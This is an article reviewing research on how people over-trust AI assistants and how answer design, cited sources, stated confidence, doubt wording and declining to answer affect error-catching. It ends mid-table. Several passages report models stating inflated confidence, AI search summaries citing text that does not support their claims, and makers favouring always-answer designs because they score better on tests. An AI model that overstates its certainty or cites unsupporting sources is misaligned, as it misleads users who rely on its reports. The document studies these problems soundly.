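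The review also identifies questions that nobody has properly tested. One is whether people are more careful with content they know to be risky, such as medical advice or figures. Researchers have studied medical questions, but they haven't compared them with less risky questions in the same experiment, so they can't tell whether the subject made people careful. Researchers have also done few studies of real customers, patients or employees using a chatbot that an organization has provided. People may trust an airline's chatbot more than a general assistant on the airline's own rules, or they may trust it less.

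### When errors are rare

Most of these experiments used a tool that was wrong at least half the time. Real assistants are wrong much less often on ordinary questions, so people may pay less attention. Someone who checks every answer from a tool that is wrong 20% of the time finds an error about once in five checks. If the tool is wrong 1% of the time, they find about one in a hundred, and the other 99 checks seem like wasted effort.

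Research on automation, which predates chatbots, describes a similar pattern called complacency, in which people scrutinize an automated aid less as their trust in it grows. Marcoccia and colleagues see a link between this and their own results. Some people in Kelley and colleagues' survey described the same change, saying they had checked an AI tool's results at first but stopped after using it for a while because it had come to seem trustworthy.

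Experiments with AI answers give only indirect evidence on whether a run of good answers makes people less careful. In Spatharioti and colleagues' first study, the tool gave a wrong answer after doing well on four tasks, and most people who received it did not look further. But nobody saw the error at the start, so the study can't show whether the earlier good answers made a difference. The rarity of errors also can't fully explain why people accept them. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half of the time, and people without feedback still accepted about four in five of the wrong answers they saw.

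People may check fewer answers, which is often reasonable when errors become less likely. They may also become worse at noticing errors when they do check. The second change would be more worrying, because users who still check their answers would be less protected than they think.

A direct test would give different groups tools that make the same errors at different rates, and compare what share of the errors each group catches. Such a test is expensive because it needs many participants when errors are rare. If each person answers 50 questions, observing 1,000 wrong answers takes 40 people when the tool is wrong half of the time, and 1,000 people when it is wrong 2% of the time. This probably helps explain why tools in experiments are wrong so much more often than the ones people use.

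### Whether deferring is a mistake

People who accept nearly everything an assistant tells them may be behaving sensibly. If the assistant is usually right about things they don't know, accepting its answers is the best strategy, and they can't be expected to guess that a researcher has sabotaged it. Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational, and that deferring to a system with a better record may be the best choice.

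Marcoccia and colleagues tried to address this reply by making the AI wrong almost every time, so that deferring to it could not be a sensible use of a reliable tool. But people may still have had reason to expect good advice. The researchers also tried the six questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong but were often right about the others, so someone used to models like these could reasonably expect good answers to most of the questions.

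Paid participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so they should have answered whenever they thought they were more likely right than wrong. Those with the AI reported an average confidence of 73.5%. If that was how likely they thought they were to be right, they expected to gain about 5 cents per answer, so the payments also made answering the correct decision. Their mistake was being too confident, and it is hard to say how unreasonable that was without knowing what they believed about AI tools beforehand.

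Giving up a right answer is harder to defend, but even that could be reasonable for someone who only faintly remembers the film. To find out whether it was, researchers would have to ask people for their own answer and their confidence in it before showing them the AI's. Replacing a wild guess with the AI's answer is sensible if the AI is usually right, but replacing an answer one is 95% sure of usually isn't.

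Shaw and Nave's third experiment tests the reply in another way, by letting people see how they were doing. Participants who received payment and feedback solved 64% of the puzzles they did alone, while the chatbot was right about half the time. Following it as a general policy was therefore no longer worthwhile, yet when they opened the chat they still accepted 58% of its wrong answers. This is better evidence of a real mistake, but it is not conclusive, because participants could consult the chatbot on only six puzzles. Most would have seen about three wrong answers at most, which gave them little to learn from.

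Researchers can also tell people how accurate the tool is, as Lu and Yin did in their second experiment. The researchers then know what a sensible participant should expect, so they can count it as a mistake when people rely on the tool more or less than its accuracy justifies.

Another test of whether people check sensibly is whether they check more when a mistake would do more harm or the question is obscure. Yazan and colleagues found that some people always check and others never do, which suggests that many follow a fixed habit instead. But their participants had little reason to vary their checking, since all six questions were trivia and they were paid 10 pence for each answer, right or wrong.

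A fairer experiment would use a tool that is right 95% of the time, tell people so, and sell them a reliable check of any answer for 10 cents. The check would be worth buying only when a mistake would cost more than $2. If people bought it when a mistake would cost $20 but not when it would cost 50 cents, their trust in the answers they left unchecked would look like good judgment. If they bought it equally often in both cases, or never, the argument that they deferred rationally would fail.

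## Designing answers that users can check

The designers of an AI tool largely decide how hard its answers are to check. They choose whether an answer appears alone or with a link, a quotation or an argument, and a user may need ten seconds to check one version and ten minutes to check another. Many tools add an explanation, which here means anything that comes with an answer to support it, from a highlighted phrase to a page of reasoning. In most experiments, explanations didn't help people catch errors, and in some they led people to accept more wrong answers.

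### A maze and a prediction

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets them check the answer. If a user asks a tool whether there is a way through a maze and it answers only "yes", the user has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the user can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a path.

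Suppose a tool predicts that a defendant will commit another crime and highlights the facts that most influenced the prediction, such as the defendant's age. The highlights describe how the tool reached its prediction. That may help a programmer find a fault in the tool, but it doesn't help a judge decide whether the prediction is right.

Highlighting part of a text can help users check one answer but not another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a tool can answer "Ulm" and highlight the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so. The user can check the answer by reading that sentence. But suppose the tool labels a film review "positive" and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, while further down the reviewer calls the film terrible. The user has to read the whole review to find that out, which makes the tool unnecessary.

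Even a drawn path allows only a partial check. If the line crosses a wall, the user can tell that the path is wrong, but not whether there is another way out. If the question is which of three exits is closest, the route to one exit is little help, because the user has nothing to compare it with. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest route to each exit would help, though they haven't tested this.

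The evidence is a table of 29 tasks from published experiments, examined for complementary performance, in which a person and a tool together do better than either does alone. In five of the tasks, the explanations let people check the answers, and all five showed complementary performance. In the other 24, the explanations did not let people check the answers, and 21 of those tasks did not show it. The remaining three did, but people who saw only the tool's answers and its confidence also achieved it, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

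The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, and five is a small number. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time and its user 60%. An explanation that persuades the user to accept every answer raises their score by 35 percentage points, but it fails the standard because the pair does no better than the tool alone. Fok and Weld have good reason to call this blind trust when the person's job is to oversee the tool, but someone who just wants to know a date may be happy with it.

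### When people bother to use an explanation

An explanation does little to help users check an answer if checking still takes as much effort as doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of a right answer. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was normally right 80% of the time, about as often as people in pilot studies. When it was wrong, any path it drew went through a wall.

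The first experiment used mazes of three sizes. The drawn path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions on grids of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares. It reduced this overreliance on grids of 50 by 50, which were the hardest to solve alone.

In the second experiment, some people got the path in words, such as "left, up, right, up". They had the same information as people who saw the line, but they had to trace the route themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the line, and about as many as people who got no explanation. In a small follow-up, the line turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

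These results fit the rule that a check is worthwhile when p × d × L > c. Drawing the path reduces the effort of checking (c), the blue line makes a check more likely to reveal an error (d), and the bonus raises the loss from a mistake (L). But explanations work unusually well for mazes, because every wrong path crosses a wall and a simple program can find the crossing and color the line. A false sentence about tax law has no similar feature that a simple program could find and highlight.

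### Links and written explanations

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding explanations and links to an AI assistant's answers to factual questions. Each of the 308 participants answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. A fictional assistant called Theta gave the right answer half the time. Its answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages.

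| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

The negative gaps mean people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because the wrong answers to these questions sounded more plausible. Explanations made people accept more answers of both kinds. Links alone made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

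The best design still depends on how accurate the tool is. With Theta, people reached the right answer 52.6% of the time when they had links alone and 51.5% when they had both. If they behaved the same way with a tool that was right 95% of the time, they would score about 71% with links alone and 77% with both. Having both would be better if the tool were right more than about 57% of the time.

An explanation alone would also raise the score with the more accurate tool, from about 65% to 75%, by making people trust it more, even if it didn't help anyone check. Fok and Weld's claim therefore holds only if deciding well means telling right answers from wrong ones.

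Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which gave people a way to check them. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which make the share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so the questions may have differed in other ways. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions, much like the blue line in the maze. That seems worth trying, since people accepted most of the wrong answers even when the explanation contradicted itself.

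### Documents, passages and arguments

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways a designer can help users check an answer against its source: showing the whole article, showing its three most relevant paragraphs, or having a model explain how the article supports the answer. They gave each of 162 people facts about threatened animals from three articles, such as where a study took place and what it found. An AI model had extracted the facts, and the researchers replaced about 30% of them with plausible errors, such as Alberta for a study in Scotland. People judged each fact with one of the three kinds of help.

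The last two columns of the table are estimates worked out from the overall rates of acceptance and accuracy.

| What people saw | Time per fact | Judged correctly | Right facts accepted | Wrong facts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

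Overall accuracy differed so little between the groups that chance could explain it. But people with the model's explanation missed far more of the errors. Their overall accuracy stayed high because most of the facts were right and they accepted nearly all of those. With a tool that was right 95% of the time, they would judge about 95% of facts correctly, no better than if they had accepted everything.

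The comparison put explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers had told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, while participants read that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct. Irons and colleagues point out that a model might do less harm if it had to argue both for and against each answer.

The paragraphs also had a drawback. For simple facts, such as a location, the three groups were about equally accurate. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to an animal, people did better with the whole article than with the explanation, and possibly better than with the paragraphs. People with the paragraphs also rejected more correct answers, perhaps because part of the support was missing. A short passage suits a single fact, but a longer answer needs a passage for each part and a way to reach the full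 text.

### Evidence on the same page

People are more likely to read evidence if they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI tool's verdicts on eight claims, including that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Each claim came with two documents, which participants could open beside the verdict with a click. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

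Some people also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the tool's uncertainty. This made them less likely to open all the documents, but it did not reliably change which verdicts they accepted. That result fits Fok and Weld's view that an explanation adds little unless it makes checking easier. Across all groups, people accepted 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, which shows that people can open the evidence and still accept a wrong answer.

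Two features of the experiment make it hard to say how much the documents helped. Everyone had them, so there was no comparison group without them. And people who didn't accept a verdict could choose to "do more research" without having to do any. Outside an experiment, they might have accepted more verdicts to save time.

Warren and colleagues left out source names so that participants' opinions of the sources would not affect the results. Participants complained, and some tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style or from whether it contained statistics. A passage full of numbers can be wrong, so a designer who quotes one should name its source.

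### A separate checking tool

Designers can also put the check behind a button. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The 477 participants thought they were helping to test a health assistant. Each asked it one question and got false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. They found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

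Some participants saw only the answer, and others also saw a small warning icon, a button they could press to check the answer, or a button they had to press before going on. The icon alone did not make people more skeptical. Trust fell only among those who pressed a button. Nearly half of those who could choose pressed it, and they may have been more suspicious to begin with. Because every answer was false, the experiment also did not test whether the button would reduce trust in correct answers.

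A checking tool can show the evidence before the answer, so that users judge the evidence first. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) built such a tool for food scientists in *VArify*. It uses a database of facts that software has extracted from more than 155,000 papers. The database can be wrong, the tool can retrieve the wrong facts, or the answer can misstate the facts it retrieved. A link beside the answer mainly helps users catch the last kind of error.

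In an earlier version of the tool, a user who asked why spinach is good for gout could open a table of the terms it had looked up. The table listed gout but not spinach, and the user could discover the problem only by noticing the missing row. The finished tool lets people correct such a search and run it again. Six people with experience in food science tried it and traced some errors to their source, though the study did not measure whether the tool made them more accurate. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that users can't notice that a fact is missing if the tool didn't retrieve it and they don't already know it.

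### When the source does not support the answer

Links and passages help only if they support what the answer says. Kim and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Liu and colleagues had people evaluate popular AI search engines. The study found that the answers often contained unsupported statements and inaccurate citations.

A newer test found the same problem in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, including models that check claims, ran the test for The New York Times in late 2025 and early 2026. It used questions from SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 factual questions written for OpenAI. One model compared each summary with the known answer, and another compared every claim in it with the text Google cited. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, gives these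 results for 1,609 summaries from early 2026:

- 39% were correct, and the cited text supported every claim.
- 52% were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim.
- 9% were wrong.

The 39% figure reflects a strict standard. A summary failed if any minor detail lacked support in the cited text, even if the text supported the main answer. Oumi also checked only the passage each link pointed to, so a claim it marked as unsupported may have had support elsewhere on the page. It found support for 67% of individual claims.

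When Oumi tested two generations of Google's model on 158 questions, the newer model was right more often, but its answers were harder to check. Wrong answers fell from 11% to 6% of all summaries, while correct answers with an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. Among correct answers alone, the share with an unsupported claim rose from about 42% to 60%.

Ortiz reports in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that Google has three objections to the test: the questions contain errors, they don't resemble real searches, and Oumi used one AI to grade another. Errors in the questions would affect the accuracy figure but not the support figure, which depends only on whether the cited text matches the summary. The second objection is fair, because the question writers kept only questions that older OpenAI models had got wrong, so ordinary searches probably produce fewer errors.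 To check the grading, Oumi reviewed a small sample by hand, including 25 correct summaries, and found few mistakes. Google has released newer models since the test.

The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, includes examples of links that failed in different ways. Google said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joining the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the organization's website, which listed him. Anyone who opened the link and found his name would have caught the error.

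In another case, opening the link would not have helped, because the source fully supported the answer but was also false. Thomas Germain, a podcast host, wrote a blog post naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, based on a championship he had made up. A day later, Google repeated the claim and cited his victory.

### Links that nobody opens

Most people never find out whether a link supports an answer. In March 2025, 900 American adults shared their browsing data with the Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* study. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, they clicked an ordinary search result after 8% of searches that produced an AI summary and 15% of those that did not. They clicked a link inside the summary in about 1% of the searches that produced one. Some didn't need to check,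 and searches that produce a summary may differ from those that don't. But users who click this rarely would find very few errors, even if the links were perfect.

People click more often in experiments. Kim and colleagues' participants opened at least one link for 26% of the answers that had them, though 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. Those who opened a link spent about twice as long on the question. When Theta was wrong, they reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them. They still kept the wrong answer most of the time, even though the linked pages were generally accurate. Designers can save users the work of finding the relevant sentence on an unfamiliar page by quoting it.

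A link can affect what people believe even if they don't open it. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, although they opened a link only 28% of the time. Some said that links made an answer more credible, and 29 people said they had rejected Theta's answer because it gave none. Oumi's results suggest that links often don't support the answers beside them, and so aren't a reliable sign that an answer is correct.

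### Redesigning one answer

The Times article also describes an answer that a better design could have made easy to check. Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened on May 11, 1986, as Jamaica's *Daily Gleaner* reported the next day. Of the three links Google provided, one led to a Facebook page that didn't give the opening date, another to a travel blog that was vague about it, and the third to a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987.

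The table shows how the work of checking changes with the form of the answer.

| What the user sees | What checking takes | What the user can find out |
|---|---|---|
| "1987" | A new search | Nothing from the answer itself |
| "1987" and a paragraph about the house | Reading the paragraph | Nothing about the date, unless the paragraph contradicts itself |
| "1987" and Google's three links | Reading three pages | That one page gives two different years |
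| "1987" and the *Gleaner*'s sentence about the opening | Reading one sentence | That the answer is wrong |

If the tool can find the newspaper report, it should of course give the right year. A good version of the answer might look like this:

> The museum opened on **May 11, 1986**, the fifth anniversary of Marley's death.
>
> *The Daily Gleaner*, May 12, 1986: (the sentence that reports the opening, with a link to the page)
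>
> Wikipedia gives both 1986 and 1987.

The answer says the museum "opened" on that date because a house might officially become a museum before it admits visitors. An ordinary program should copy the newspaper's sentence from the page, because a model could change the wording when retyping it. The newspaper's name and date show that the report comes from the time of the event. Anyone who remembers that Marley died in 1981 can also add five years and confirm that the dates agree.

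The last line applies Fok and Weld's point about the three exits. A tool that only seeks support for its first answer may find a page that gives the year as 1987 and quote it. To avoid this, the tool can search for each plausible year and show the best evidence for any that remain in dispute. The answer leaves out the history of the house because it would make the answer more persuasive but no easier to check.

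Quoting the supporting sentence in an answer makes a check worthwhile for many more people. If a user's time is worth $15 an hour, reading three pages at a minute each costs 75 cents, while reading the quoted sentence takes perhaps ten seconds and costs about 4 cents. Suppose 9% of such answers are wrong, as in Oumi's test, and either check would catch 90% of the errors. Reading the pages is then worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than about $9, while reading the sentence is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than about 50 cents.

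### Answers that no quotation can settle

Users can't confirm from a single passage that something doesn't exist, but they sometimes can from a complete list. The Hall of Fame's website listed 165 members. If Google had shown the names around "Ma" in alphabetical order, users would have seen at once that he was there. There is no complete list of everything two drugs can do together. A tool can quote a dated entry from a drug database, but the entry shows only that its compilers had found no interaction by that date.

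Links from a summary to the original can't show what the summary leaves out. For a prediction, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, there is nothing to quote yet, so the most useful thing a designer can show is how often similar predictions have come true. If someone asks whether a poem is good, a quotation can illustrate a critic's reasons, but readers who see the same lines may still disagree.

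Users can partly check the answers to many practical questions. If a photographer wants to deduct the cost of a suit, the tool can quote the tax rule alongside the closest official example it finds, and state how the photographer's situation differs from that example. The photographer can then ask an accountant whether the difference matters.

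## Designing assistants that show doubt, decline to answer or slow the user down

When quoting a source can't settle a question, such as whether the photographer's suit is deductible, an assistant can still report how likely its answer is to be wrong, decline to answer, or make the user stop and think before accepting the answer. These designs work best when the assistant shows doubt mainly about its wrong answers, because showing the same doubt about every answer also makes people reject right ones.

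### What "80% sure" should mean

An assistant's stated confidence is calibrated if the answers it calls 80% certain are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other figure it gives. Suppose an assistant says it is 80% sure of each of ten answers, and eight are right. Its confidence matches its record, but the user can't tell which two answers are wrong.

A second assistant also gets eight of ten answers right. It gives five answers a confidence of 100%, and all five are right. It gives the other five 60%, and three of those are right. This assistant is calibrated too, but it also discriminates, since both errors are among the answers rated 60%. A user with time to check five answers could catch both. A third assistant that gets eight right but rates all ten at 98% is overconfident, and its ratings don't help the user choose which answers to check.

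Ten answers can illustrate calibration, but testing it takes hundreds. An assistant whose answers each have an 80% chance of being right will get exactly eight out of ten right only about 30% of the time.

If an assistant accurately states how sure it is, the user can decide from that figure whether to check. In the earlier example of the museum's opening hours, checking was worthwhile if the chance of error was above 5.3%, so the user should accept an answer the assistant is 97% sure of and check one it is 85% sure of.

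### How well models' confidence matches their accuracy

Models tend to be overconfident, especially on hard questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. On easy questions, they were often underconfident.

In one of the tests, models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and then estimated the chance that the guess was close enough. When it had to be within a year, their average estimate was 34.2%, but the chance was 9.6% according to US life tables. Over the whole test, the estimates of models that reason before answering were much closer to the truth on average. Their average estimate was 53.5% and the true figure was 54.2%, while the other models estimated 66.5% on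 average when the true figure was 52.8%.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Some were unknowable for anyone who hadn't been there, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They used the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the stated chance of being right, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and honesty gives the lowest expected score. A model with a 70% chance of being right can expect 0.21 if it says 70%, but 0.30 if it says 100%.

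Someone who guesses at random among four options and gives 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875, where lower is better. Five of the 15 models did worse. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. But the score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A model that is right 83% of the time and always gives 83% confidence would score 0.14, even though its confidence levels wouldn't help users tell which answers are wrong.

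A model can be calibrated on one task and overconfident on another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models read values from charts and answer questions about a folder of financial documents. On the charts, the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 97.9%, and it was right 97.1% of the time. On the documents, its stated confidence was still about 98%, but it was right only about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the documents but underconfident on the charts. The document test had only 41 questions, so the exact figures may differ in a larger test.

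Very high confidence can be informative in some models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on proofs and found none well calibrated overall. Even for the best three, confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 12 or 13 percentage points. But at GPT-5.2's highest level of confidence, the difference was less than one point.

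### A useful ranking from bad probabilities

Confidence figures that are far too high can still show which answers are better than others. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, for which it rated its chance of success at 50% or higher. It gave a figure for each problem and then tried them all. The researchers set aside 13 problems, mostly because they were already solved or badly stated.

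| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model solved nine open problems, but its stated chances of success implied that it would solve about 54. Still, in about 71% of pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, it had given the solved one the higher chance. A mathematician who tried only the 17 problems with a stated chance of 75% or more would have had four successes, more than three times the success rate for the rest.

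The way the researchers chose the problems probably made the overconfidence look worse. If a model picks the problems it rates itself most likely to solve, it will include many whose difficulty it has underestimated. The same could happen with an assistant that answers only when its confidence is high, so designers should measure its accuracy on the questions it answers.

### What readers take from an answer

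Chatbots usually answer in prose without stating their confidence as a number, so readers have to judge it from the wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information about confidence is lost this way. They took each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users don't see. Participants read the model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The questions were multiple-choice for GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and short-answer trivia for GPT-4o.

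The researchers then measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where chance would give 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, and the readers' confidence scored 59% to 60%. The internal confidence therefore contained information about the models' errors that readers didn't get from the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the answers' accuracy.

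A second round of experiments varied the wording and length. Some participants saw only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Others saw the same level of confidence with a short or long explanation. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the sentence alone, a difference small enough to be chance.

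Steyvers and colleagues also selected the cases in their data where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, with "I am not sure" for low confidence and "I am sure" for high. They did not run a new experiment. In these cases, readers' estimates were closer to the models' accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer when they doubted the model's. A warning of doubt would be most useful outside the experiment, where they could look up the answer or ask someone.

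Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on a trivia answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% when it began "I'm pretty certain it's". Few designers would expect such a gap between "sure" and "certain". When the answer began "I would answer it's", which expresses hardly any confidence, people still relied on it 68% of the time. Numbers would avoid some of this ambiguity, but people often misread probabilities and find words more natural. An assistant can give both, as in "I'm not certain, about 60%".

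### Testing "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested doubtful wording before the experiment with the fictional assistant Theta, which some of the same researchers ran. In the study, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few of them could have answered from memory. They could use any source they liked, and three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, which were right half the time. For two of these three groups, half of the AI answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

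| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with general doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person doubt made people agree with the AI less often and answer more accurately. Doubt expressed in general terms had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. People who saw first-person doubt also checked more often when an answer expressed doubt, searching the internet 34% of the time, compared with 23% when it did not.

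The researchers added the doubt at random, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. It helped because half of the answers were wrong, so nearly any reason for caution was useful. In the first-person group, doubt raised the share of correct final answers from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. If these rates held for other tools, random doubt would help only with tools that were right less than about 74% of the time. With a tool that was right 95% of the time, it would lower people's accuracy from about 90% to 87%. Doubt shown only on wrong answers would improve people's accuracy on those answers without reducing it on the correct ones.

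Kim and colleagues' figures show no overall tendency for people to trust an answer more when it lacks the doubt they see in other answers. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw any doubt. One participant, however, did assume that the AI was mostly right when it seemed confident.

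Microsoft's design guidance recommends first-person expressions of doubt, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with the product's users. Companies may also have a commercial reason for caution, because people in Kim and colleagues' experiment wanted to use the system less when it expressed doubt in the first person (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25).

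### When an assistant should decline

An assistant that declines to answer some questions gives fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Suppose it gets 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on 80 of them and a 40% chance on the other 20, and it can tell the two kinds apart. If it answers everything, it can expect 84 right answers and 16 wrong ones. If it declines the 20 doubtful questions, it can expect 76 right and 4 wrong, which is 12 fewer wrong answers and 8 fewer right ones.

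The better policy depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the table, a right answer scores one point, declining scores zero, and a wrong answer loses points.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer everything | Decline the 20 doubtful questions | Decline everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 76 | 0 |
| 1 | 68 | 72 | 0 |
| 9 | −60 | 40 | 0 |
| 20 | −236 | −4 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues propose scoring tests with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence an assistant needs before it should answer. Under this rule, the assistant should decline doubtful questions, which it is 40% likely to get right, once the penalty is above two-thirds of a point. Above 19 points, it should decline even questions it is 95% likely to get right.

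Declining only the doubtful questions requires discrimination, the ability to tell which questions those are. Without it, an assistant that declined 20 questions at random would lose about 17 right answers to avoid about 3 wrong ones. That would be worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer were above 5.25, and then declining every question would be better still.

The table also assumes that users get no answer elsewhere when the assistant declines a question. If they took the 20 doubtful questions to a source that is right 90% of the time, they would have 94 right answers and 6 wrong ones. Apart from the effort of asking 20 more questions, that is better than 84 right and 16 wrong, whatever the penalty for wrong answers. An assistant that declines to give a court deadline should therefore say which office to call. In a long answer, it can leave out just the claim it doubts, as long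 as it tells the reader what is missing.

Makers may still prefer an assistant that answers everything. On the many tests that don't deduct points for errors, it would score 84 and the more careful one 76. Users may also be unhappy with the careful assistant and could easily conclude that it knows less, because they notice every time it declines but would never have noticed most of the 12 errors it avoided.

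Models may also refuse for reasons other than doubt. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, most refusals came on questions about the exact words of well-known books, and most of those refusals were about copyright. Claude and the newer Gemini models rarely declined, and expressed doubt by stating low confidence. This lets users decide how heavily to weigh errors, which suits them better than a fixed policy if the confidence figures are accurate. The researchers also cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, which found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining.

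### Warnings and highlighted words

A general warning, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", is the easiest measure for a company to add, but the evidence for it is the weakest and most mixed in Blanchard and colleagues' review. In one study they describe, such a warning made no clear difference to how much medical students followed ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses. In another, measures that drew attention to sources made people more skeptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims.

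Readers can learn which answers to doubt from a warning about a known weakness, but not from a general one. In the experiment on comparing cars, for example, a note to "check whether this figure is for seats up or down" would have shown people what to look for. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which descriptions of where an AI tool tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. They consider such warnings promising, though the evidence is limited. The maker also has to know where the tool fails in order to write them.

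Highlighting can show doubt about individual words. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared it with two other designs in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. The experiment used equal amounts of good and bad advice.

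One group saw the advice unchanged, and a second saw it with a reminder to verify the information. A third saw it with the words the model had assigned low probability in red or pink. The fourth got reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it. The table shows how often people changed their first answer on the LSAT questions to match advice that differed from it.

| Design | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap (points) |
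|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 |
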